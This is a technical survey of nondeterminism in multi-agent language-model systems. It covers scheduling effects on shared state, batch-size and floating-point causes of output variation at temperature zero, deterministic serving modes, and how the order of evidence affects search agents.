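# Nondeterminism in multi-agent language-model systems and in the models they call

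## What it means for a system of model calls to be deterministic

A program is nondeterministic if it can behave in more than one way from the same starting point, as systems built on large language models often do. The basic unit of such a system is the model call, a single request in which a language model receives text and returns generated text. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as running a command or searching a database, and feeds the results back to the model. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task and exchange messages or share files. The harness is the ordinary software around the models that builds the prompts, parses the outputs, runs the tools, sets time limits and determines what runs next.

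A system of model calls can produce different results when run twice on the same task. One possible cause is per-model nondeterminism, where the model returns different outputs for the same input text. Another is software-level nondeterminism, where the results differ even though every model call returns the same output for the same input text, for example because two messages arrived in a different order or a tool timed out. Whether the two are really distinct is partly a question of terminology, but it also matters in practice because a developer with a failed run has to know where to look. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the developer may be unable to tell whether a failure came from a genuine defect, sampling, the environment, or some mixture of these.

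### One agent, round by round

In a tutorial on why agents vary between runs, Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write an agent's work as a loop. At the start of round r the agent is in a state

Sᵣ = (G, Cᵣ, Mᵣ, Toolsᵣ, Eᵣ),

where G is the user's goal, Cᵣ the conversation so far, Mᵣ memory and retrieved material, Toolsᵣ the tools on offer, and Eᵣ the environment: files, database contents, web pages, the clock. The harness writes some of this out as a text, the context, and sends it to the model. The model generates an output Yᵣ, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The harness parses the output into an action, Aᵣ = Parse(Yᵣ). A tool carries out the action and returns an observation, Oᵣ = ℰ(Aᵣ; Eᵣ), which depends on the action and also on the environment at that moment. Then the harness updates the state and the cycle starts over:

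Sᵣ → Yᵣ → Aᵣ → Oᵣ → Sᵣ₊₁

The recorded sequence of outputs, actions and observations in one run is the run's trajectory.

The running example is a customer who disputes a refund. With invented scores, the model gives a probability of about 64% to looking up the order, 20% to escalating the case to a human, 14% to asking a clarifying question and 2% to denying the request. Greedy decoding, which users normally request by setting a parameter called temperature to 0, always takes the token with the highest score, so it picks the lookup every time. A sampling decoder chooses using a pseudo-random number instead, and it escalates about one time in five. From that point, a run that escalates has different actions, observations and states from a run that looks up the order, though both began with the same customer message.

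Even the sampling decoder is random only in a qualified sense. Before anyone fixes the pseudo-random number generator, Yᵣ is a draw from a distribution. If Rᵣ stands for the internal state of the generator, D for the decoding procedure and P for the model's token probabilities, then

Yᵣ = D(P(· | Sᵣ), Rᵣ),

and this is an ordinary function, provided that the model's weights, the context, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment also stay the same. Hydari and Iqbal prove the point by induction on two copies of a model. If both copies have the same context and the same generator state, they compute the same probabilities and make the same draw. So they pick the same token, append it, and again have the same context.

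Each condition in that argument can fail, as can other conditions later in the loop. Hydari and Iqbal group these possible failures by the layer where variation enters.

| Layer | What can vary | What someone would have to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The token the decoder draws | Model, context, decoder settings, generator state |
| Serving | The model's scores, through numerical precision, routing, a new model version, or the other requests in the same batch | Versions, numerical routines and batching, which a customer of a hosted service usually cannot control |
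| Context construction | The text that reaches the model: retrieved documents, memory, tool list, policies | A saved copy of the constructed context |
| Parsing and orchestration | The action or path the harness takes from an output: validation, retries, fallbacks, timeouts | Parser version, validation rules, application state, timing |
| Tools and environment | The observation that comes back from live databases, web pages, files or the clock | Snapshots, simulated tools or recorded results |

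Setting the temperature to 0 addresses only the decoding row, not the other four, so Hydari and Iqbal advise interpreting "temperature zero" narrowly.

The definitions of per-model and software-level nondeterminism divide this table between serving and context construction. Above the division, the same input text can produce different outputs. Below it, the input text itself changes, or the harness and tools do different things with the same model output. Hydari and Iqbal put their main division one row higher, calling token sampling intrinsic and grouping serving with tools and live data as extrinsic. Both divisions are valid. Theirs separates deliberate randomness from all other sources, while dividing at the input text has the advantage that an experimenter can check it by comparing texts.

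### Deterministic given what?

The loop already suggests that "is this system deterministic?" has no answer until someone supplies a list of inputs. Edwards, in *On Determinism*, makes this exact. Take a system specification s and the inputs i that a model of computation accounts for. Let c stand for the choices an implementer or a running machine makes, and e for everything in the surroundings that the model of computation leaves out. The implementation p is deterministic if

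p(s, c)(i, e) = (d(s, i), b)

for some function d. The outputs that count depend on s and i alone. The choices c and the surroundings e may affect only b, the behaviour nobody has listed as output, such as how long the program takes or how much power it draws.

Edwards's plainest example is the programming language C, which programmers tend to think of as deterministic. C's standard function `time()` returns the current time. Because programs can call it, C is deterministic only if the inputs include the time of day and fine details of how fast the program executes. Another example is closer to the problem with agents. The C standard doesn't specify the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, so after the call `foo(a=1, a=2)` the variable `a` may hold 1 or 2. Edwards's compiler could warn about that line, but it gave no warning when he moved the two assignments into separate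 functions.

Whether a system is deterministic depends as much on what counts as an output as on what counts as an input. The article *Determinism*, in *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems*, treats determinism as a property of models, never of physical systems, and defines behaviour relative to a chosen observer. For language-model systems, *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) represents the observer as a projection π that keeps only the properties of a result that later steps use. Two results y and y′ are equivalent exactly when π(y) = π(y′). For a coding agent, π might keep the tested behaviour, the affected interfaces, new dependencies and security findings, but drop the wording of the code, so two runs with quite different patches can count as the same behaviour. Mandl and colleagues have the designer fix π before the run starts, which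 is sensible because someone who chooses π afterwards can make nearly any system look deterministic.

### Three agents and a shared note

So far we have considered a single agent whose environment Eᵣ changed for outside reasons. When there are several agents, they also change each other's environment. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, model a multi-agent system as n agents acting on one shared environment, each with its own internal state and its own ordered sequence of actions. These sequences set the order of each agent's own actions but not how the actions of different agents interleave. The interleaving that occurs in a run is that run's schedule.

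A toy example shows how much the order in which agents act can matter. Agents A, B and C share a text file, the note. A always appends the line "Tuesday", and B always appends the line "Thursday". C reads the note and answers the question "Which day is the meeting?" with the first line it finds. Each agent is deterministic, since the same input text always produces the same output text. The user asks the same question each time, but the three agents can act in six different orders.

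| Schedule | C takes the first line | C sorts alphabetically, then takes the first line |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Tuesday | Thursday |
| B, A, C | Thursday | Thursday |
| A, C, B | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| B, C, A | Thursday | Thursday |
| C, A, B or C, B, A | no answer | no answer |

In the first two rows, both lines are there when C reads. Without sorting, the answer depends on whether A or B wrote first. Sorting removes that difference from the answer, but the note still differs between the two schedules, so the nondeterminism is visible only to an observer who watches the file.

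Sorting the lines is not enough to make the whole system deterministic. If C can read before A and B have both finished, it may find only one line or none, so the harness must also make C wait for both. The repaired system then always answers "Thursday", but only because of alphabetical order, which is a poor basis for choosing a meeting day, so a deterministic system can still give a wrong answer.

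In Edwards's terms, the unsorted system is nondeterministic if its inputs are the three agents and the question, but deterministic if the inputs also include the schedule. Someone who logs only the user's question and the final answer will find two different answers to the same question, and may blame the model. If they also log the full text C received, they will see "Tuesday, Thursday" in one run and "Thursday, Tuesday" in the other, and will find that C always gave the same answer to the same text.

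### When deterministic parts make a deterministic whole

Computer scientists worked out the general version of this long before language models. Lee (2006), in *The problem with threads*, begins with an ordinary sequential program. The machine is in some state bₙ. A control function c looks at the state and selects an instruction from the program p, and the instruction turns the state into the next one:

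bₙ₊₁ = p(c(bₙ))(bₙ)

Every step is a function and the whole run is a composition of functions, so deterministic parts give a deterministic result. Now let two programs run as threads, that is, as sequential processes sharing one memory. The equation becomes

bₙ₊₁ = pᵢ(c(bₙ))(bₙ), with i either 1 or 2,

and nothing in it determines i. At each step either program may go next. Two programs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

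Lee points out that two programs that compute the same function when each runs alone may not be interchangeable once other threads run beside them. In the toy case, a version of C that answers from the last line behaves exactly like the original on every note with one line, and differs from it only when A and B have both written. Testing an agent by itself is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave alongside others. Tests of the whole system can also miss faults if they exercise only the common schedules. Lee's group wrote multithreaded code with design reviews, code reviews by concurrency experts, and regression tests that covered every line. The code ran in wide use for four years before it deadlocked, with threads stuck waiting for one another. Multithreaded software can thus be nondeterministic too, although Huo and colleagues describe traditional software as deterministic when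 they contrast it with agents.

Gilles Kahn's process networks are the classic example of composition rules that preserve determinism. As *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) describes them, each process may compute, put a message into a buffer, or take a message from a buffer. A process must suspend if it tries to take a message from an empty buffer, and it may not try to receive from several channels at once. Under these restrictions, processes can run in parallel, each at any speed, without race conditions (outcomes that depend on which process acts first).

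Edwards explains why this works by treating each process as a function from the full history of messages on its input channels to the full history on its output channels. Because a process waits when an input channel is empty, further input can add to the messages it has already sent but can't change or retract them. Connected together, functions of this kind form a system of equations with a unique least solution, and running the processes in any order approaches that solution. The sequence of messages on each channel is therefore the same in every run, even if their timing varies.

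In a version of the toy case rewired along Kahn's lines, A and B each have a private channel to C. C reads A's channel first, waiting as long as necessary, and then reads B's. C now answers "Tuesday" in every run, even when B finishes an hour before A. The shared note worked like what Lee calls a Merge block, a component that combines two streams in whatever order their items arrive. Lee does not object to Merge blocks, and his examples contain one. He wants programmers to start from deterministic interactions and add nondeterminism explicitly where it is needed.

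Several common practices in agent harnesses break Kahn's rules. A harness that takes whichever of three search results returns first is listening on several channels at once. One that waits sixty seconds for an agent and then continues without it lets an empty channel affect the computation. An inbox shared by all agents is a merge. Replacing shared files with messages does not by itself make a system deterministic, since, as Lee notes, programmers can make message passing as nondeterministic as threads. Lohstroh, Menard and colleagues (2021) find in *Toward a Lingua Franca for Deterministic Concurrent Systems* that actors, program components that interact by sending messages, also allow nondeterminism unless something constrains their interactions.

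Kahn's result assumes deterministic processes, and language-model agents mostly are not deterministic. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, list this among the ways such agents break the assumptions of older coordination theories. Each agent's output is a sample from a probability distribution, so a specification that presumes deterministic processes holds at best in expectation. Kahn's result can still apply if each agent has its own pseudo-random generator, the serving layer is held fixed, and the generator's starting state counts as an input. Each agent is then a function of its inputs, and in a Kahn network the schedule adds no variation to the outcome. The generators must be separate because if all the agents draw from one in order of arrival, the schedule decides which agent gets which number, and fixing the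 seed no longer fixes each agent's output.

Serializability, a guarantee from database theory, is weaker than determinism, though the two are easy to confuse. It requires concurrent work to have the same outcome as doing that work in some sequential order. Yang and colleagues recommend that multi-agent systems adopt the idea. It rules out lost updates, where one agent's write silently erases another's, but it allows any sequential order. In the toy case, A before B and B before A are both sequential orders, so a serializable system may answer "Tuesday" on one run and "Thursday" on the next.

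### Three ways to be distinct

There is a reasonable case for treating the two kinds of nondeterminism as one. Sirjani's *Taming the Power of Nondeterminism* proposes to treat concurrency, the environment, and human or AI behaviour uniformly, as nondeterministic evolution over time. A scheduler that picks the next agent and a model that picks the next token both resolve a choice the specification left open. This approach is right for proving that something bad never happens, because the proof must cover every possible execution, however the choices were made. The toy case also gives the view some support, because a seed and a schedule are both unlisted inputs under Edwards's definition.

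A developer who wants to repeat a failure, or a researcher who wants to know why a benchmark score changed, needs more than that. For them, "distinct" could mean three things, which may lead to different answers.

The two kinds of nondeterminism can share causes, even though a decoder's random draw has little in common with a slow network connection. Scheduling can cause per-model nondeterminism, because the batch a request lands in depends on which other requests reach the server around the same time, and the same text can produce different outputs in different batches. A model's output can also affect scheduling. A model that happens to write a longer answer finishes later, and so changes the order in which the agents act. Yang and colleagues observe that model calls take seconds to minutes while tool actions take milliseconds, so differences in answer length can easily change that order.

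Either kind of nondeterminism can occur without the other. In the toy case, the answer varies even though no agent does. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives a formal counterpart. It models agents that read shared memory, generate for a while and then write, and it treats every model call as a deterministic function of what the agent has read and the tools it can see. A model checker, a program that searches the possible executions of a small formal model, still found examples of four kinds of concurrency fault, with only two agents and at most four operations. In one kind, an agent bases a write on a value that another agent has replaced since it was read. Conversely, a single agent that has no tools and samples its output has essentially no schedule to vary, but its output still varies. Khan says that deployed models do not meet his assumption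 of determinism, and a counterexample from a model checker does not show how often the fault occurs in practice.

Measurements can't easily separate the two kinds of nondeterminism, because both usually operate at once in a real system. *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (2026), a study of search agents, calls an agent schedule invariant for a measured outcome if changing the order in which its evidence arrives leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged, with the question, evidence, retriever and model settings all fixed. The definition compares distributions because a sampling model can give different answers even when the schedule stays the same. Suppose agent C becomes a sampling model that answers from the first line 80% of the time and from the second line otherwise. Two runs with the same schedule, A then B then C, will disagree with probability 0.32. If one run has A first and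 the other has B first, they will disagree with probability 0.68. One pair of conflicting answers therefore can't show that the schedule affects the outcome, but the difference between these rates over many runs can.

We can see that gap only if we set or record the order. If A and B come first equally often and nobody records which did, this C answers "Tuesday" in half of all runs, as does a C that ignores the order and tosses a coin.

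## Why one model gives different answers to the same prompt

A decoder turns a language model's token scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ/T),

where yᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. As T approaches 0, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score, which is why a temperature of 0 stands for greedy decoding. Sampling runs with different seeds differ by design, but greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so the same prompt ought to produce the same text every time.

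Setting a model's temperature to 0 often doesn't make its answers identical. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a model with publicly available weights, at temperature 0 and collected 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and more differences appeared later. The company then replaced some of the numerical routines on the server and repeated the test, and all 1,000 texts were identical.

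### Addition that depends on order

The explanation starts with rounding. A floating-point number holds only a fixed number of significant digits, so a computer may have to round after every addition. Many models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 changes the result. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

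The 32-bit format FP32 gives the same result for both orders in this example because it has 23 fraction bits, compared with 7 in BF16. Extra precision makes these differences smaller and rarer but does not eliminate them. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, shuffled and added them 10,000 times using Python's standard 64-bit numbers, and got 102 different totals.

### Why a repeated multiplication agrees and a busy server does not

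Rounding is why the order of addition matters, but it doesn't explain why that order would change between runs. A common explanation, which Thinking Machines Lab calls incomplete, is that a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once and partial results are added in whatever order the cores finish. Yuan and colleagues say that thread scheduling determines the order of a sum, and the lab quotes a sentence from their paper as an example of the incomplete explanation. Its counterexample is a short program that multiplies the same two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, in BF16. All the results agree to the last bit, even though the program involves both rounding and many cores.

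Most kernels (the small programs that run on a GPU) fix the order of addition in advance, so repeating a sum on the same numbers gives the same result. To sum 100 numbers, a kernel can have five cores add 20 each and then combine the five subtotals in a set order, so it doesn't matter which core finishes first. Finishing order matters only if the kernel uses atomic addition, where each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. Generating text with a language model rarely requires atomic addition.

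Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether answers vary because parallel GPU operations finish in a different order each time. The tests covered a range of models on two unmodified inference engines. Once Cankaya fixed the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs, and batch size, repeated runs matched bit for bit, even on different cards of the same GPU model. Some models compressed to integer weights were an exception. When Cankaya switched off one kernel for a compressed version of Qwen 3 8B, the engine used another that relied on atomic addition, and repeated runs diverged. Finishing order therefore explains the variation from a few kernels, but it can't be the main reason that servers vary.

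On a busy server, the batch size keeps changing. Servers process requests together because this is much more efficient than taking them one at a time. In a second demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows, starting with that same row, by the same matrix and looked only at the first row of the result. The two answers are mathematically equal, but on the GPU they differed by as much as 1,669.25. The inputs were large, with single products reaching a million, which exaggerates the gap. Rerunning the script gives the same discrepancy every time.

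Batch size can affect rounding because fast kernels adapt to the amount of work. A matrix kernel typically cuts its output into tiles and gives each tile to one core. An output of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 × 128, while an H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 132 cores. To avoid leaving half the chip idle, a kernel may split each sum between two cores and add the two halves at the end. A larger batch makes enough tiles to keep the cores busy, so each core computes whole sums by itself. Both methods add the same numbers but group them differently, which changes the rounding. The same happens in attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens, and in normalization, which rescales the values between steps.

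*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways the batch affects the sum. The engine chooses which kernel to run based on quantities such as the number of tokens in the batch. Caching also affects the sum, because the engine groups its sums differently when it processes a 100-token prompt and then generates 50 tokens than when it processes all 150 together. This matters for agents because they resend a growing conversation with every call, and the server may or may not still have the earlier part in its cache.

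Leaving out a term specific to their own system, Xin and colleagues write the output of a request as

y = F(x, s; M, D; B),

where x is the prompt, s the sampling seed, M the model, D the deployment (engine, GPUs and so on), and B the state of the batch, including the other requests, the request's place among them and how much of its prompt is cached. The system is batch-invariant if y is the same for every possible B. Without batch invariance, F is still an ordinary function, but a user who sends x and s has no control over B and usually can't see it.

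In Cankaya's tests, changing the number of neighbouring requests could change the output, but changing their content never did. The dependence on B therefore does not mean that text leaks from one user's request into another's. Some adjacent batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave identical results.

Batch-invariant kernels use the same grouping whatever the load. For attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, a conventional kernel might divide the tokens evenly among however many cores it uses, for example into four groups of 250. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixed the group size at 256, so 1,000 tokens always form three groups of 256 and one of 232. The replacement kernels in the Feynman experiment were of this kind. The variation disappeared while the prompt, model and decoder stayed the same, which is good evidence that batching caused it, though only for one prompt on one model.

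### From the last bit to a different sentence

A change in the last bit of a score usually has no effect on greedy decoding, because the best token is well ahead of the second best. It can change which token is chosen when the two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the answers diverged at that word. Near-ties are common in reasoning models because they write a long chain of working before they answer.

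The example also shows that rounding differences can grow to several percentage points as they pass through a model. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied this growth by making tiny changes to a model's input vectors. Most of the changes vanished in the early layers, but a few grew rapidly. In another test, they took an input for which the top two tokens were almost tied and varied it across a grid in steps of 10⁻¹⁰. The winning token differed between about 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points, in a speckled pattern with no clear boundary. The tests used artificial changes to the input rather than the rounding differences that batching produces, but they suggest that the winner is practically unpredictable near a tie.

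Once two outputs differ by one token, the model is continuing a different text in each. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent the same requests again at six per second so that the server batched them. Most pairs of outputs matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, however, most pairs differed again almost immediately. Comparing whole texts therefore makes a server look much less consistent than comparing individual token choices would.

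### How often outputs differ

Xin and colleagues ran two models on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, using greedy decoding on the engine SGLang. They varied only the load, sending the problems eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. With standard settings, the text changed between loads on 790 problems (60%) for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 (37%) for Llama-3.1-70B. Most of these changes did not affect the final answer, which changed on only 33 and 16 problems respectively. In SGLang's deterministic mode, no text changed. The experiment supports the Feynman result on a much larger set of prompts.

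Yuan and colleagues tested whether four models would give the same output under twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. With greedy decoding, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave diverging outputs on over 90% of problems in the MATH500 benchmark in BF16 and on 2.2% in FP32. On AIME'24, a competition set of only 30 problems, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens in BF16. Because the equipment changed as well as the batch size, these figures do not measure how much one unchanged server would vary between runs.

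FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. Both approaches make a flipped token less likely, but neither fixes the order of addition, so neither guarantees identical output.

Customers of hosted services can't choose the number format or the kernels. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five hosted models, including GPT-4o, on eight multiple-choice tasks, running each task ten times with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed. On college mathematics, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for half of the questions, but it didn't produce the same text in all ten runs for any of them.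 On a navigation task, it gave the same answer every time for 99.6% of the questions and the same text every time for 46%. Longer outputs were less stable.

Atil and colleagues could only guess at what happened inside the services. When they ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, its output was deterministic. This is consistent with the batching explanation, but the local test changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate batching as the cause. All five models are now old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones.

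Some services do not let users request greedy decoding. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 had no temperature setting, and so measured the model's variation by running the task three times. The overall success rate stayed near 96%, and the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for 33 of 43 requirements.

### Deterministic serving in late 2026

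The two main open-source inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, now have a deterministic mode that whoever runs the server can switch on. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still described its mode as beta in November 2026. vLLM's mode supports recent NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and some Intel hardware, and developers have checked it on models including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* names varying batch sizes as the main source of nondeterminism, and SGLang's mode builds on the Thinking Machines kernels.

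Deterministic inference is slower, and estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Thinking Machines Lab's first version took about twice as long as standard vLLM, and an improved attention kernel cut that to 1.6 times as long. When SGLang's deterministic mode came out, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34%. In 2026, Xin and colleagues measured larger slowdowns with bigger models spread over four GPUs.

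| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's modified vLLM, 2025 | 1,000 outputs of about 100 tokens, one GPU | 42 seconds, against 26 for standard vLLM |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2026 | Xin and colleagues' workloads, four GPUs | 1.59 to 6.34 times the standard time per token |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, 2026 | The same study | 2.83 to 10.3 times |
| Detent, 2026 | The same study | 1.01 to 1.22 times |

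The highest ratios should be read with some caution, because at least some come from tests in which requests arrived faster than the slower system could handle them, so waiting time kept growing. Xin and colleagues also designed Detent, the system that performs best. It keeps the fast kernels but stops the engine from choosing between them based on the batch. It needs to be tuned in advance for the expected traffic, and one model took more than four times as long with the wrong tuning as with the right one.

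A deterministic mode also slows every request, including those that don't need it. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang served ten requests at 845 tokens per second. Adding an eleventh raised throughput to 931, but when the eleventh needed deterministic output, throughput for the whole batch fell to about 415. Their system, LLM-42, generates text at full speed and then recomputes the recent tokens in batches of a fixed shape. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last one that did. More than half of requests needed no correction. But when Xin and colleagues tested their port of LLM-42 on live traffic, it was slower than Detent even when only 2% of requests had to be deterministic.

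*CoRun* (2026) gets the same guarantee with ordinary kernels by padding batches to a repeatable shape, so that the kernels always do their sums in the same order. The Chinese developer DeepSeek instead wrote batch-invariant kernels for its own training and inference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls their overhead "minimal", without giving a figure, and recommends them for debugging and for keeping training consistent with later use.

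These guarantees apply within one deployment. Even with batch-invariant kernels, a different type of GPU can produce different output. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tries to solve this by restricting the arithmetic to operations that every GPU rounds identically. A developer who reruns a task on a cluster with different GPUs may therefore get different text, even though both clusters are deterministic.

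### A hundred calls in a row

An agent may call a model dozens or hundreds of times in one run, so even a small chance of deviation on each call can make the whole run unlikely to repeat. Let pᵢ be the probability that call i repeats its earlier output, given that every call before it did. The whole run repeats with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. If a run has 100 calls and each pᵢ is 0.99, this probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

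| Chance that one call repeats | 10 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.0007 |

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reported that outputs at temperature 0 failed an exact match between 1% and 7% of the time, the range spanned by the lower two rows. Long outputs can match far less often. In the Feynman experiment, no single text made up more than 7.8% of the completions, so two completions picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching.

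Real calls are neither equally stable nor independent. Unequal stability lowers the chance that a whole run repeats. If 98 of 100 calls always repeat and two repeat half the time, the average is still 0.99, but the run repeats with probability 0.25. Dependence between calls can raise that chance, because an unusual load may disturb many calls in the same run and leave other runs untouched. In the extreme case, where all 100 calls change together in one run out of 100, the whole run repeats with probability 0.99.

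An exact match is also a stricter test than many systems need. In the data-processing study, a second model that compared meanings judged over 99% of outputs equivalent. A harness that extracts only a command from each output will also ignore changes in the surrounding explanation. But the full output often goes back into the agent's context, so even a harmless change of wording in one call gives the two runs different prompts from the next call on.

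### A system that changes its own batches

The requests in a batch can also come from agents in the same system. Suppose agents A and B share a private server with no other users, and both use greedy decoding. In one run, A's database search finishes quickly, so the server computes B's early tokens in a batch of two, alongside A's next request. In another run, the search takes a second longer, and the server computes those tokens in a batch of one. B's prompt is the same in both runs, but if the two most likely candidates for one of those tokens are nearly tied, the delay in A's search may change what B writes.

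The variation in B counts as per-model nondeterminism, but its cause is a delay in another agent's tool. If B's new text is longer, B's request also stays on the server longer and changes the batch size for whichever agents call next, which can change their texts too. In Xin and colleagues' load test, changing the number of simultaneous requests was enough to change texts and sometimes answers. But the test varied the load far more than two agents would, so we can't infer from it how often this would happen in a small system.

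A developer can use batch-invariant serving to break this link without controlling the timing. A slow database can then still change the order of events, but it can't change B's output unless it also changes B's prompt. For anyone who only needs to check a run afterwards, Cankaya suggests recording the batch size at each step, which adds less overhead. This takes one integer per step and is enough to recompute the outputs exactly if the hardware and software are known and no kernel uses atomic addition.

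SGLang's deterministic mode also covers sampling with a fixed seed, but it can fail when requests in the same batch use different decoding methods. Xin and colleagues found that the output of a seeded request changed in all 20 tests in which a neighbouring request used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens. The output did not change when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling. If several writer agents use sampling and one checker uses greedy decoding, the writers could therefore produce different drafts depending on when the checker runs, even with fixed seeds and deterministic mode on.

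## Search agents given the same documents in different orders

Even with batch-invariant serving, a slow tool can change the prompt that a model receives. *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever*, a paper from Nanyang Technological University, measures how much this matters for agents that search for documents. One of its questions requires comparing the dates on which film directors died. In two recorded runs, the agent received the same six documents in different orders and used its only search after the second document. In the first run, an early document named one director, K. Subash, so the agent searched for his biography, found the date of his death, and answered correctly. In the second run, that document arrived later, so the agent used its search to find out who the director was. It never got the date and did not answer correctly.

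The researchers took questions that require several documents to answer from three public collections, 2Wiki, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. For each question they prepared a fixed packet of six documents that left out one the agent needed. The missing document was in a searchable corpus of between about 118,000 and 509,000 paragraphs. The agent could search once or answer without searching. The retriever ranked paragraphs by matching words and always returned the same five for the same query. Because the packet and the retriever were fixed, any difference in what an agent retrieved had to come from its decision about whether to search and what to search for.

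Each question ran twice in each of eight delivery orders. The agent had to decide either after two documents or after all six. In one version it updated its notes as each document arrived, and in another it read the available documents together, sorted by an identifier. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran on 600 questions at temperature 0, and GPT-5.6 Luna ran on 400 of them. There were eight combinations of model and task, counting the two types of 2Wiki question as separate tasks.

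### Subtracting the disagreement that would occur anyway

Because model output varies anyway, the researchers measured how often runs disagree when the order stays the same, and subtracted that. To compare two sets of retrieved documents, A and B, they used the Jaccard distance,

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. An agent that answers without searching has retrieved the empty set, and two empty sets have distance 0. If x₀ and x₁ are the results of two runs in one order, and y₀ and y₁ are the results of two runs in another, the excess disagreement is

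½[d(x₀, y₁) + d(x₁, y₀)] − ½[d(x₀, x₁) + d(y₀, y₁)].

The first bracket compares runs across orders and the second compares runs within each order. In an invented example, each search returns two documents:

| | Repeat 0 | Repeat 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First order | {a, b} | {a, c} |
| Second order | {a, d} | {d, e} |

Within each order, the two sets share one document out of three, so both distances are 2/3. Across orders, {a, b} and {d, e} have distance 1, while {a, c} and {a, d} have distance 2/3, averaging 5/6. The excess is 5/6 − 2/3 = 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. Someone who ran the agent once in each order would see about 83% disagreement on average and might attribute all of it to the order, although most of it also occurs when the order stays the same.

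The researchers put a meaningless marker in each prompt, one for repeat 0 and another for repeat 1, and used the same two markers in every order. Runs with the same marker might agree more often for that reason alone, so the formula compares only runs with different markers, and never x₀ with y₀. Because the markers differ, the subtracted part includes any sensitivity to the marker as well as sampling and batching effects. It is therefore not purely per-model nondeterminism, which concerns identical input texts.

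The excess also doesn't measure the share of runs that timing changed. For the sampling version of agent C in the shared-note example, the disagreement was 0.32 in the same order and 0.68 in opposite orders, so the excess is 0.36. Reversing the order changed its chance of answering "Tuesday" from 0.8 to 0.2, a shift of 0.6. When only two answers are possible and the marker has no effect, the expected excess is the square of this shift, so a modest excess can reflect a large change in behaviour.

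Order can have an effect even when the expected excess is zero. For outcomes that either match or don't, the researchers show that the expected excess is ½ δ₀·δ₁, where δ₀ lists how much each outcome's probability changes under marker 0 when the order changes, and δ₁ is the corresponding list for marker 1. If the order mattered only with marker 0, δ₁ would be zero and so would the expected excess.

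Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, did a similar subtraction for models that read both text and images. They measured how often answers changed when they shuffled the input, and subtracted how often answers changed when they sent the input six times in the same order. They too treat the difference as an estimate of extra instability and do not attribute individual changes to one cause.

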